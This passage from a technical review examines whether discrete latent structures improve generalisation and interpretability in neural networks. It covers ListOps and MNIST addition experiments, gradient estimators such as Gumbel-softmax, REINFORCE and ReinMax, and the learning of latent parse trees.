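# Do discrete latent structures make neural networks generalise better and easier to interpret?

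## The claim and what it would take to test it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results. In most networks these are vectors, lists of real numbers that may have hundreds of entries, none with an assigned meaning. Some networks also make discrete choices, such as selecting one parse tree for a sentence, labelling an image as a 7, or picking one of several subnetworks to run next, and the later computation depends on that choice. Researchers who build such models expect them to be more accurate on inputs unlike the training data, and expect a person to be able to follow the computation.

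Friede and Niepert's *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* (2023), first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, claims that models combining discrete and continuous components are compositional, "tend to generalize better, and are more interpretable". *Emergence of Machine Language* (2022) makes the claim more bluntly, listing poor generalisation and a lack of interpretability among the shortcomings of continuous features. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) repeats the claim for language models that carry out their intermediate reasoning in discrete codes instead of words.

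*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) motivates the approach by comparing older pipelines with end-to-end networks. In a pipeline, a separate program such as a parser analyses the input and passes its analysis to the next program. People can inspect the parse and use it to explain the result, but the parser's mistakes carry over, and it needs its own training data. End-to-end networks do without the parser and often beat the pipeline, but they lose the step that people could inspect, and they have trouble with longer inputs and new recursive combinations of known parts. On this view, a network that infers a discrete structure for itself should combine the strengths of both.

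### Latent variables, discrete and continuous

A latent variable is a quantity that the data do not contain, so a model infers it from its input. Any hidden layer would fit that description, so Niculae and colleagues add the condition that the modeller designs a latent representation to capture a specific aspect of the input.

*ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) introduces a synthetic task to test whether networks can learn to parse. The input is an expression such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], whose value is 9 because the smaller of 4 and 7 is 4, and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. The training data contain the string of symbols and the final 9. The tree that shows which numbers belong to which operator and the intermediate 4 are latent, meaning that the training data need not include them.

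The other example is MNIST addition. The input is a pair of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The only label is their sum, so the individual digits are latent. If the images show a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, which fits nine ordered pairs of digits, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0.

A *discrete latent variable* is a latent variable that takes one of a finite set of values. In the simplest case, the model picks one of K categories, represented by a list z with a 1 for the chosen category and zeros elsewhere. A learned table W converts this choice into a vector, v = zᵀW, which is the row of W for that category. The rest of the network is ordinary, but it can receive only K different vectors. A continuous layer can pass on any vector, so in a model of handwritten digits it can pass on the slant of the handwriting along with the digit.

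A tree is a set of choices that constrain one another. Niculae and colleagues describe it by marking every possible link from one symbol to another as present or absent, and allowing only combinations in which every symbol has one parent and no links form a loop. This leaves (n+1)ⁿ⁻¹ possible trees for n symbols. The ListOps example has nine symbols (counting "[MAX" as one), so it has a hundred million possible trees.

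A module is a subnetwork meant to carry out one reusable operation. Choosing a module also means picking one of K options, but the choice selects a function to apply, such as MIN rather than MAX, whereas the digit category selected a vector to pass on.

Discrete choices are hard to train because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the choice unchanged, which gives no gradient. Many of these models therefore train with a *relaxation*, a smooth approximation of the choice, and make discrete choices only at test time.

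### Structure and values

A ListOps model can be discrete in its structure, meaning which parts it combines, or in its values, meaning what it passes on after combining them. For example, a model may choose a definite tree but still pass a real-valued vector up from [MIN 4 7]. A model may also be given the tree and pass up exactly "4".

The reasons for expecting a benefit from structure differ from those for discreteness. Nangia and Bowman's argument for structure is about memory. A network that reads from left to right must keep track of every operation it has opened and not yet closed, so it needs more memory as nesting deepens. A network that follows the tree needs only enough memory at each node to process one list. This is a good argument for combining things in the right order, but it holds equally well when the vectors are continuous or the tree is supplied, so by itself it doesn't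 support discreteness.

The argument for discrete values is that they can correct small errors. If the vector that stands for 4 is slightly off, a continuous model feeds the slightly wrong vector into the next operation, and over ten levels the errors can build up. A discrete model replaces the slightly wrong vector with the exact vector for 4, but if it picks 5 instead, it loses all information about the 4. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) cites earlier experiments in favour of discrete latents. It also cites another possible explanation, the hypothesis that discrete values encourage generalisation because they are sparse (most entries are zero).

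| Model | Structure | Values passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-tree models tested by Nangia and Bowman | discrete, learned | real-valued vectors |
| Friede and Niepert, ListOps | discrete, learned | one of ten digits |
| The same model with the true graph | supplied | one of ten digits |
| Its continuous rival with the true graph | supplied | real-valued vectors |
| Friede and Niepert, MNIST addition | fixed: two images, one addition | one category per image |

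### Which generalisation

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* is accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) distinguishes productivity (success on inputs longer than any in training) from systematicity (success on new combinations of learned rules).

A ListOps input can exceed the training data in several ways. *Length generalisation* means handling inputs with more symbols. *Depth generalisation* means handling more deeply nested operators, where depth is the largest number of operators nested inside one another, as defined in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (2024). The running example has depth 2. *Argument generalisation* means handling operators that take more items; MAX in the example takes four. The three are easy to confuse because an expression with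 more arguments or deeper nesting also tends to be longer. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) vary them separately in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*. They train on lengths 5 to 40, depth up to 3 and at most nine arguments, then test on lengths up to 200, with maximum depths of 3 and 5 and limits of nine and fourteen arguments.

The separation matters because success in one direction does not carry over to the others. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) trained a model on expressions of up to 100 symbols and gave it the correct parse of each, called the *gold tree*. Its accuracy stayed near perfect at lengths of 900 to 1,000, but fell to about 80% when the lists had ten arguments instead of at most five, even though the model still received the gold tree.

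An expression's nesting depth can overstate the depth of computation it requires. Csordás and colleagues point out that MIN, MAX and MED (the median) can yield the right answer before a model has worked out all their arguments. In the running example, the MAX list already contains a 9, the largest digit, so a model can ignore the inner MIN. The expression has a nesting depth of 2 but requires only depth 1. Csordás and colleagues therefore generated expressions that require computation at every level, with depths up to 5 for training and 7 and 8 for testing, and a cap of 50 symbols for both. Friede and Niepert used only MIN, MAX and MED, leaving out the modular sum, which always needs every argument, and otherwise kept the settings of the original generator. Some of their depth-8 and depth-10 test items are therefore probably easier than their nesting depth implies.

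Testing whether a network handles new combinations requires a different design. One could withhold every training pair in which a 3 stands next to a 5, or show MIN inside MAX and MAX inside MED but never MIN inside MED. A separate test could change the image statistics by rotating the digits or taking them from other writers. This makes recognition harder but leaves the arithmetic the same, so a network with a perfect addition step can still give the wrong answer because it read a 3 as an 8.

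### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Friede and Niepert's comparison on MNIST addition has an interpretability column with the entries "Yes" and "No", and the continuous baseline gets "No". The entries describe how the models work and are not based on any measurement. Interpretability covers at least four testable properties, and a model may have some of them without the others.

The internal value may be readable, which requires a rule for turning it into something a person understands. Even when the value is just one of ten categories, that rule may not be obvious. A network that learns to add at the same time as it learns the digits could use category 7 for every 3, as long as its addition step adapts, and then somebody has to work out which category stands for which digit. For longer codes, the rule can itself be a neural network. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* trains a decoder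 to translate the codes into sentences, and the decoder sometimes writes "Ethan" instead of "Eliza" or "miles" instead of "meters". The paper describes these errors as harmless. Its evidence for readability is a case study, which can show that some codes are readable but not how many.

The value may also be correct. For ListOps the measure is *intermediate accuracy*, how often the internal values match the true results of the inner operations. For learned symbols such as digits it is *concept accuracy*, how often the symbol matches the thing it should stand for. Friede and Niepert measured intermediate accuracy and found that one version of their model answered 96.1% of expressions correctly, but only 70.9% of its intermediate values were right. Shortcuts like those just described would explain part of such a gap. In their example, [MAX 2 [MAX 4 7]], the answer is the same whichever MAX the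 7 belongs to.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the structure one reads off a model is what determines its output. The way to test it is to intervene: change the internal value, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, did this to DLR-SFT, by its name a fine-tuned version of the method in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*. They could recover intermediate reasoning from its codes. Yet exchanging the codes for those of another problem left accuracy at about 0.53, and deleting them only lowered it to 0.51, whereas hiding the question from the part of the model that answers brought it down to 0.01. The answers came from the question and hardly at all from the codes. The same experiments show why deletion alone is too weak a test. In a continuous system, RoT, deleting the latent vectors reduced accuracy from 0.43 to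 0.01, but vectors from a different problem served almost as well as the right ones, at 0.42. That model needed something in the slot and was indifferent to what. (Wei and colleagues are proposing a continuous method of their own, which gives them an interest in the failings of both predecessors.)

Finally, the value may come out the same when the model is trained again from a different random start. If it does not, what a person learns from reading the values in one trained copy applies only to that copy. Nangia and Bowman compared the trees from four training runs of each of two latent-tree models and found that the runs agreed with one another hardly more than random trees do. This failure is not inevitable, since the model in *Ordered Memory* (2019) recovered the correct ListOps trees in all three of its runs. When the values are categories, a repeatability test has to allow for different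 numbering, because two runs may find the same ten digits but number them differently.

None of the four properties is by definition limited to discrete models. For instance, Csordás and colleagues traced the steps of a ListOps computation through the attention patterns of a fully continuous network in the examples they inspected.

### Holding everything else equal

We can credit discreteness for a discrete model's better performance only if the model beats a *continuous counterpart*. This is a model that is as similar as possible, except that it passes on real-valued vectors where the discrete model makes a discrete choice. Published comparisons often lack a close counterpart, because models with discrete components tend to have other advantages too.

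The discrete model may be given a structure, such as a gold tree or, in MNIST addition, a ready-made program for adding. It may be trained on labels for intermediate steps, such as the inner 4, as well as for the final 9. It may apply the same weights at every step, so that whatever it learns about MIN at depth 1 is available at depth 8. Csordás and colleagues count this sharing among the conditions for generalising to deeper problems, and they use it in a continuous network. The models can also differ in size, training time, tuning and the number of steps they run at test time. For expressions of depth d, Friede and Niepert ran their graph network, which passes messages between linked symbols, for d rounds, in effect supplying it with the depth. An LSTM, a standard network that reads its input in sequence, is not given the depth.

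In Friede and Niepert's MNIST addition experiment, the discrete model leads the continuous baseline by nine percentage points, but the two models differ in several of these ways. The discrete model encodes each image separately with one shared encoder, while the baseline receives the two images joined together, so its later layers cannot apply what they have learned about the first digit to the second. The discrete model trained for thirty epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16, and the baseline for one epoch in batches of 2. The parameter counts also differ slightly. Because they had no validation set, Friede and Niepert recorded each model's best score on the test set. Discreteness may explain part of the nine-point lead, but this experiment does not show how much.

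Ray Chowdhury and Caragea used a better design. They gave all their main models the same recursive cell, the function that merges two vectors into one, and varied how the model decides the order of merging: from gold trees, by hard choices, by a relaxation, or strictly from left to right. Differences between these models therefore come much more from structure than from the cell. Since all of them pass on continuous vectors, the experiment doesn't test the effect of discrete values.

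Friede and Niepert's most useful comparison for testing discrete values gives the true ListOps graph to both the discrete model and a continuous one. The discrete model extrapolates far better to deeper expressions, and structure cannot be the reason because both models have the same graph. The models also differ in two smaller ways. At each round, the discrete model combines incoming messages with a symbol's original vector, while the continuous model uses the symbol's current state. The discretising step also reuses the network's output classifier and its table of digit vectors, so intermediate results and final answers share an encoding. A continuous model could share an encoding too if it passed on the average of the ten digit vectors, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, instead of picking one. That would be a closer counterpart to the discrete model than the continuous model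 in the paper.

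## How networks are trained through discrete choices

Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It works backwards through the network, calculating how much the loss would change if each intermediate quantity changed slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

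The gradient calculation fails at a discrete choice. The network computes a score for each category, called a logit, and picks the category with the highest score, an operation written argmax. Niculae and colleagues reduce the problem to a binary choice with a single score s, where the network outputs 1 if s is positive and 0 if it is negative. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where the output jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along a path, so every layer before the choice receives no learning signal, while the layers after it train normally.

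The survey describes three ways to train a network through a discrete choice. Relaxation smooths the choice, surrogate gradients keep the choice but substitute a made-up derivative, and probabilistic estimation treats the choice as random and differentiates the average loss.

### Smoothing the choice

For the coin flip, a relaxation replaces the jump with the sigmoid curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which climbs from 0 to 1 and has a slope everywhere. For K categories the equivalent is the softmax, which turns the logits θ₁, …, θ_K into positive weights that sum to 1:

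p_j = exp(θ_j) / Σ_k exp(θ_k)

The network then passes on an average of all K rows of its table W, weighted by p, instead of a single row. The gradient is exact, there is no sampling noise, and the rest of the network runs only once. Niculae and colleagues count relaxed models among the most stable to train. This is expected, since a relaxed model is an ordinary continuous network.

Training on a blend of the options minimises the loss of the average choice, when the aim was to minimise the average loss over choices. In general, the two are the same only if everything downstream is linear. A network that has learned to work with a blend of 3 and 8 may do badly at test time, when it has to take one or the other. Some choices, such as between two architectures or between two programs to compile and run, have no sensible blend.

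### Substituting a derivative

The straight-through estimator uses the argmax to compute the network's output, but treats it as the identity function or a softmax when computing gradients. This is easy to implement, needs one run of the network, and ensures that later layers receive only discrete values during training. The resulting gradient estimate is generally biased, but *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes that it is correct on average when the downstream function is linear.

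An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average over many random draws and the true gradient. Its *variance* is how much it scatters from one draw to the next. Using more samples reduces the variance but not the bias, and takes more computation.

Niculae and colleagues report a comparison by Mihaylova and colleagues (2020) on a task where the correct hidden values were known. Relaxations and surrogate gradients reached similar accuracy on the final task. Relaxations converged faster and depended less on the random initialisation, but were worse at recovering the intended discrete values. Relaxations may therefore be a poor choice when the goal is to interpret those values, even though they train more smoothly.

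### Averaging over choices

Suppose the network draws category j with probability p_j, and let f(j) be the resulting loss. The average loss is L̄ = Σ_j p_j f(j). The probabilities vary smoothly with the logits, so L̄ has a gradient even if the downstream computation is a program that accepts only discrete symbols.

When there are few categories, this sum can be computed exactly by running the rest of the network once for each category. This adds no bias or variance to the gradient, and the results are usually good. Unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, the amount of computation grows quickly when choices follow one another. For example, four ten-way choices in a row give 10,000 combinations.

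REINFORCE, also known as the score function estimator, replaces the sum with samples. It draws a category z, runs the network once, and uses

f(z) · ∇ log p(z)

as its estimate of the gradient. The estimate has no bias and places no conditions on the downstream computation, and some latent-tree models learn their parses this way. Its weakness is variance. Suppose one category leads to a loss of 5.1 and another to 4.9. Either draw produces a large push against whichever category came up, and only the small difference between the pushes, averaged over many draws, contains useful information. Subtracting a baseline such as the running average of past losses makes the pushes smaller without changing their average, because ∇ log p(z) averages to zero. Niculae and colleagues advise against ever using REINFORCE without a correction of this kind.

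A compromise is to use sparsemax, a variant of the softmax that, unlike the softmax, can make most of the probabilities exactly zero, so that the exact sum has only a few terms. Correia and colleagues (2020) tested this on a communication game, which Niculae and colleagues describe. One network picks one of 16 images and sends a single code word from a vocabulary of 256, and a second network must identify the image. The best sampling method succeeded 55.36% of the time. The full sum reached 93.37% and needed 256 runs of the receiving network, while the sparse sum reached 93.35% with 3.13 runs on average. The message was one discrete word in every case, so the 38-point gap between sampling and the two sums came from the training method. The saving isn't guaranteed, since sparsemax can keep every category when their scores are nearly equal.

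### The Gumbel-softmax

Friede and Niepert train with a relaxation that also includes randomness. It starts from the Gumbel-max trick, an exact way to draw a category with the softmax probabilities. One adds independent noise ε_j to each logit and takes the largest total:

z = the category j with the largest θ_j + ε_j, where ε_j = −log(−log u_j)

and each u_j is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Noise of this shape follows the Gumbel distribution. All the randomness now comes from outside the network, but the argmax is still there. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces it with a softmax that has a temperature τ:

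z_i = exp((θ_i + ε_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((θ_j + ε_j)/τ)

Here is one draw for three categories with logits 2, 0.5 and 1.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Softmax probability | 0.629 | 0.140 | 0.231 |
| Noise in this draw | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Logit plus noise | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Relaxed sample, τ = 4 | 0.328 | 0.282 | 0.390 |
| Relaxed sample, τ = 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.938 |

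Category 3 wins this draw even though category 1 has the highest logit. Over many draws, category 3 wins about 23% of the time. The temperature doesn't affect which category wins, but it does change what the network passes on. At τ = 4 the network passes on a nearly even blend of three vectors, and at τ = 0.25 it passes on almost exactly the vector for category 3.

A low temperature τ therefore brings training closer to the hard choices made at test time and reduces the bias. It also raises the variance. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains that dividing by a small τ amplifies the noise along with the logits. A straight-through version passes on the hard sample and uses the relaxed one only for the gradient. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves that some bias remains in this version however low the temperature is, assuming the downstream function is sufficiently smooth.

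### Why chains of choices are harder

Friede and Niepert's ListOps model has four discrete choices in a row between input and output, whereas most earlier work had only one. Its graph network runs for five rounds, and after each of the first four it converts every symbol's state into one of the ten digits.

To see what goes wrong, differentiate the relaxed sample. A change in logit θ_j changes z_j at the rate z_j(1 − z_j)/τ and every other z_i at the rate −z_i z_j/τ. All of these rates contain the factor z_j. Their squares add up to

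(z_j²/τ²) · [(1 − z_j)² + Σ_{i≠j} z_i²]

and neither term in the square bracket can exceed 1, so the total is at most 2z_j²/τ². Taking the square root and multiplying by the gradient that arrives from downstream gives Friede and Niepert's bound:

|∂L/∂θ_j| ≤ (√2/τ) · ‖∂L/∂z‖ · z_j

In the last row of the table, category 2 has z = 0.005, so at most about 3% of the downstream gradient can reach its logit, even if category 2 is the right answer. A category that the network hardly uses therefore receives little gradient and stays unused. Friede and Niepert saw this in MNIST addition, where models assigned images of different digits to the same category. In one run, the gradient of one category's logit stayed close to zero and accuracy plateaued until the category came into use and its average probability jumped to 0.1.

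One might blame the relaxation, but the exact gradient has the same property. Differentiating the average loss L̄ gives

∂L̄/∂θ_j = p_j · (f(j) − L̄)

which also shrinks in proportion to the category's probability. REINFORCE has this as its average too, so a perfect estimator would still leave a neglected category with almost nothing to learn from.

A chain of discrete steps adds a second problem, saturation. When z = 0.99 for one category at τ = 1, the derivative of that entry with respect to its own logit is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Four such factors multiplied together reduce the gradient to about one hundred-millionth of its size, if the layers in between neither amplify nor shrink it. Real networks don't follow this calculation exactly, but Friede and Niepert measured the same pattern on ListOps, where the average gradient reaching a discrete step was smaller the further that step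 was from the loss.

### More noise, and a temporary bypass

To keep categories from being neglected, they multiply the Gumbel noise by a scale β and raise β during training. The hard samples then follow the softmax of θ/β. In the example above, category 2 is chosen in 14% of draws at β = 1 and 28% at β = 4. Raising the temperature instead would only have made each sample softer, without changing which category had the largest value.

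The schedule keeps τ fixed and raises β from 0 according to β_t = τ(1 − e^(−γt)). At β = 0, the model computes a plain softmax without noise. On ListOps, γ is 0.008 and β changes ten times per epoch, so the noise reaches 55% of its final scale after ten epochs and then levels off at β = τ. Gradients are steady early on, and later the noise causes neglected categories to be selected often enough to receive gradients. Friede and Niepert tested the schedule on its own on MNIST addition, averaging eight models for each setting. With β fixed at 1 and τ at 8, accuracy never exceeded 70%. Raising β worked better than the usual practice of lowering τ.

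The remedy for vanishing gradients in a chain is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that the gradient has a direct path around the layer. Around a discrete step this creates a difficulty, because the continuous input u would get past the bottleneck and the later layers would come to depend on it. Friede and Niepert therefore drop the connection at random. With v for the vector that the discrete step produces, the model passes on

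- u + v with probability 1 − α
- v alone with probability α

and α rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The expected derivative of the output with respect to u is (1 − α) times the identity, plus whatever gets through the choice. At α = 0.5, half of the downstream gradient gets past the step however saturated it is. On ListOps α grows by 0.002 per update, so the bypass disappears after 500 updates, half-way through the 100 epochs. (The appendix prints the schedule as max(1, 0.002t), which would remove the bypass from the start; min must be what they meant.) Since α and β both start at zero, training begins with an ordinary continuous network and gradually turns it into a discrete one. At test time no bypass is left.

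### The ablation

Friede and Niepert then removed each remedy in turn from the ListOps model that infers its own graph, and ran each version eight times. The figures are percentages, with the spread across runs.

| Training | Final answers correct | Graph links correct | Intermediate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remedies | 96.1 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| Without the noise schedule | 95.1 ± 1.7 | 76.9 ± 12.1 | 66.3 ± 9.2 |
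| Without the residuals | 74.8 ± 11.5 | 43.9 ± 30.3 | 29.4 ± 18.6 |
| With neither | 56.2 ± 5.0 | 15.1 ± 7.7 | 12.7 ± 3.2 |

The residuals account for most of the improvement. When they are present, the noise schedule adds only one point of accuracy, but it makes the runs much more consistent, reducing the spread in correct links from 12 points to 1. Without the residuals, the schedule adds nearly 19 points, so each remedy partly makes up for the absence of the other. A spread of 30 points around an average of 44 suggests that some runs found most of the graph and others almost none of it. With neither remedy, the intermediate values are right about as often as a uniform guess among ten digits.

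The residual connections bypass only the choice of digit, yet the links improve from 43.9% to 82.3%, plausibly because the gradient for the links has to pass back through the digit steps and the residual connections let it through. Friede and Niepert concede that they don't know how to put such a bypass around a structural choice, or how to use one where only hard decisions make sense, so a model that has to commit to a parse can't use the method directly.

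All four rows describe the same kind of model at test time, with the same discrete steps. An LSTM reached 91.5% on the same data. Before Friede and Niepert added the residuals, their discrete model was 17 points behind the LSTM, and a reader could easily have concluded that forcing intermediate results into ten categories discards too much information. With both remedies, the discrete model is ahead by nearly five points. A poor result for a discrete model may therefore show only that the training failed. Low accuracy on the training data and a wide spread between runs are warning signs of this. But if a model fits its training data in every run and still fails on longer inputs, the optimiser is probably not the cause.

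Good results also warrant caution. A discrete model that outperforms others after this much special treatment should be compared with a continuous model tuned just as thoroughly, ideally with its own noise schedule.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved the estimators without removing the trade-off between bias and variance. Much of it builds on ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023. The straight-through estimator in effect predicts how the loss would change between two categories from the slope at one of them. ReinMax averages the slopes at both, which is more accurate and so less biased. However, its estimates vary more. Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on the same partly trained model in *Beyond ReinMax*. They propose two variants with less variance that beat ReinMax at training discrete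 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a discrete code and reconstruct it. Both variants have more bias than ReinMax in practice, and an extra sampling step makes them about three times slower than the simpler estimators.

For continuous variables, the standard way to estimate gradients is to follow a sample as the parameters shift and multiply its movement by the slope of the downstream function. In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) prove that, for common discrete variables, no estimator of this form is exact for every differentiable downstream function. They instead require exactness only for polynomials up to a chosen degree and pick the estimator whose weights vary least. In their experiments, it matches or beats tuned alternatives and runs faster, mainly on count variables such as Poisson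 variables. Choosing a higher degree can lead to high variance, which for their degree-4 Poisson estimator grows without limit as the expected count approaches zero. For one-of-K choices, their degree-2 solution is the same as an estimator that Hooper and Shekhovtsov published in 2026. He and Wu report that this estimator should in theory have less variance than ReinMax, but does not consistently do better in experiments.

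Autoencoders and topic models are also an easier test than ListOps, where one discrete step feeds the next four times over. Better estimators reduce the error in the gradient, but they cannot enlarge a true gradient that is close to zero because the network neglects a category or has saturated. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploring Discrete Representations in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Friede (2023) judges that strategies like the noise schedule and the residuals can significantly mitigate the difficulty. He and Niepert are more cautious in their joint paper, where they call models with discrete nodes "considerably more challenging" to train than standard networks, even with both remedies. The newer estimators give no reason to revise that judgement for long chains.

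## Learned parse trees on ListOps

A network that builds a parse tree makes one discrete choice after another, and a bad early choice affects every later one. Nangia and Bowman created ListOps to find out whether networks could learn such trees from final answers alone. Latent-tree models had already done well at classifying English sentences, but their trees followed no recognisable grammar. Either the models could not parse, or classifying the sentences did not require parsing. Parsing is essential on ListOps. The rest of the task is easy for a model with the right tree, and Nangia and Bowman know of no effective strategy that differs much from following it.

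The dataset has 90,000 training expressions and 10,000 test expressions. Each is a list of single digits and nested lists, and begins with one of four operators: MAX, MIN, MED (median) or SM (sum modulo 10). Every answer is a single digit, and the ten possible answers are about equally common.

Each expression comes with a reference tree in which every node merges two neighbours. The tree builds each list from the operator, adding one item at a time. In [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], it joins "[MAX" to 2, then adds the 9, the finished inner list, the 0 and the closing bracket. This order keeps the intermediate results small. After "[MAX 2 9", a model needs to store only the operator and the 9. A model that started from the right-hand end would have to store every digit until it reached the operator. The average tree depth is 9.6. This figure counts the merges above each symbol, so both long lists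 and nesting increase it. In the example, "[MIN" has six merges above it, although the expression has a nesting depth of only 2.

The same bookkeeping puts numbers on the memory argument for trees. For MAX, MIN and SM, an unfinished list comes down to an operator and a running result, which makes 30 possible states. With five such lists open at once, a network that reads from left to right must distinguish 30⁵, or about 24 million, combinations, and each further level multiplies the number by 30. A network that follows the tree needs only 30 states at any depth. (MED needs more, which matters for longer lists.)

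Nangia and Bowman designed the dataset so that a small tree network given gold trees would succeed and an LSTM with far larger vectors would fail. They chose simple operators over ones like multiplication because the simple ones produced a wider gap. The LSTM's low score is therefore more a result of the dataset's design than a discovery about LSTMs, and they accept that a large enough recurrent network with enough data could in principle solve the task. The open question was whether a model could close the gap without being given the trees.

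### Building a tree by merging neighbours

Take the expression [MAX [MIN 4 7] 2], which has seven symbols if the closing brackets count separately. A latent-tree model starts with one vector r for each symbol. A function f, the cell, can merge two neighbouring vectors into one of the same size. The model tries f on all six neighbouring pairs and scores each result with a learned vector q:

s_i = q · f(r_i, r_{i+1})

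It replaces the best-scoring pair with its merged vector, which leaves six vectors and five pairs, and repeats the procedure until one vector remains. A classifier reads the answer from that vector. If every choice is right, the merges go like this:

| Merge | Sequence afterwards | What the new vector must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [MAX · ([MIN 4) · 7 · ] · 2 · ] | MIN, 4 so far |
| 2 | [MAX · ([MIN 4 7) · ] · 2 · ] | MIN, 4 so far |
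| 3 | [MAX · ([MIN 4 7 ]) · 2 · ] | 4 |
| 4 | ([MAX [MIN 4 7 ]) · 2 · ] | MAX, 4 so far |
| 5 | ([MAX [MIN 4 7 ] 2) · ] | MAX, 4 so far |
| 6 | ([MAX [MIN 4 7 ] 2 ]) | 4 |

If the model instead begins by merging the inner closing bracket with the 2, the new vector has to record both that the inner list has ended and that the outer list contains a 2. The cell must then separate these facts later. A flexible cell can sometimes do this, so a wrong tree makes the right answer harder to reach but not impossible.

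Only neighbours can merge, so there are fewer possible trees than in the earlier count for arbitrary links. There are still 132 for these seven symbols and more than 10⁵⁶ for a hundred. The training data provide one digit of feedback per expression.

### The failures of 2018

Nangia and Bowman tested two latent-tree models. ST-Gumbel follows the procedure above and trains its choices with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and keeps a stack of partial results. At each step it either puts the next symbol on the stack or merges the top two entries, and it learns these decisions with REINFORCE. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, and a TreeLSTM that merges vectors along the gold tree.

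The table shows accuracy in per cent. It shows the agreement between trees as an F1 score, which measures how far two trees group the same stretches of symbols together and is 100 when the trees are identical.

| Model | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy, four runs | Agreement between runs | Mean agreement with gold trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM with gold trees | 98.7 | – | – | – |
| LSTM | 74.4 | 71.5 | – | – |
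| RL-SPINN | 64.8 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| ST-Gumbel | 61.0 | 57.6 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| Random trees | – | – | 30.1 | 24.2 |

Both latent-tree models did worse than the LSTM, which has no tree, and the trees they learned in different runs agreed at a rate near chance. RL-SPINN's agreement with the gold trees ranged from 18.5 in one run to 71.1 in another, with an average of 39.8. A fixed rule of always adding the next symbol to everything before it would score slightly higher, at 41.6.

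Nangia and Bowman suspect that the latent-tree models never settled on one way of parsing. An LSTM can adapt to the fixed order in which it combines its input, but a cell whose parser keeps changing has no stable order to adapt to. The latent-tree models improved with training sets of up to 990,000 expressions, but the LSTM improved faster. Nangia and Bowman concluded that the latent-tree models "may be incapable of learning to parse".

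### Training the parser at its own pace

A year later, Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, kept ST-Gumbel's merging procedure but trained the parser with REINFORCE, because they suspected that bias in ST-Gumbel's gradient estimates could explain its failure. Their model reached 99.2% on average over five runs. REINFORCE, which RL-SPINN had also used, has its own problem, called coadaptation. The parser receives noisier gradients than the part of the network that computes the answer, so it learns more slowly. The faster part adapts to whatever trees the parser produces early on. After that, unfamiliar trees lead to worse answers even if they are correct, and the training signal steers the parser away from them.

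ST-Gumbel uses the same cell to score merges and to compute the answer. Havrylov and colleagues gave each job its own parameters so they could train the two at different speeds. Their REINFORCE baseline for each expression is the result the model gets when it takes the highest-scoring merge at every step. If the baseline were a running average of past results, the parser would learn to avoid good merges that happened to occur in long expressions, because long expressions are harder than short ones.

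They combined this baseline with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. PPO divides a sampled tree's probability under the updated parser by its probability before the update, and removes the incentive to push this ratio more than a set distance from 1. This limit prevents overshooting, so the parser can take several steps on the same samples (15 in the main experiment) and keep up with the rest of the network.

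Neither the input-dependent baseline nor PPO was enough alone, with mean accuracies of 64.0% and 66.5% respectively. PPO with a running average had a mean of 67.5%, although one run reached 96.0%. Sharing parameters between the parser and the rest of the network lowered the mean to 64.7%. Replacing Adadelta with the more common Adam lowered the full method's mean to 73.0%.

A parser that makes the same kind of hard choices as ST-Gumbel's can therefore learn ListOps and generalise to longer expressions. Havrylov and colleagues trained their model on expressions of up to 130 symbols, and it lost little accuracy at lengths of up to 1,000. Separating the parser from the other component also led the two to specialise. The parser's final vectors were almost identical for all valid expressions, and comparing a vector with a valid one detected expressions with a missing operator or bracket 99.99%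 of the time. A classifier trained to detect the same errors from the other component's vectors was right only 75% of the time.

### Trees without hard choices

Two other models solved ListOps by relaxing the tree. *Ordered Memory* presents a network that, like RL-SPINN, reads from left to right with a stack. After each symbol it prepares a series of candidates: the symbol alone, the symbol merged with the latest entry on the stack, that result merged with the entry before it, and so on. When the next symbol arrives, the network has to decide how far the merging should have gone. It spreads a weight over the candidates instead of picking one, and updates each slot of the stack by

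new slot i = (1 − w_i) · old slot i + w_i · candidate i

where w_i is the combined weight on slot i and all older slots. If the whole weight falls on one slot, this is an ordinary stack operation: the network overwrites that slot and the newer ones and leaves the older ones untouched. If the weight is spread out, the stack holds blends. The network uses these soft weights at test time too.

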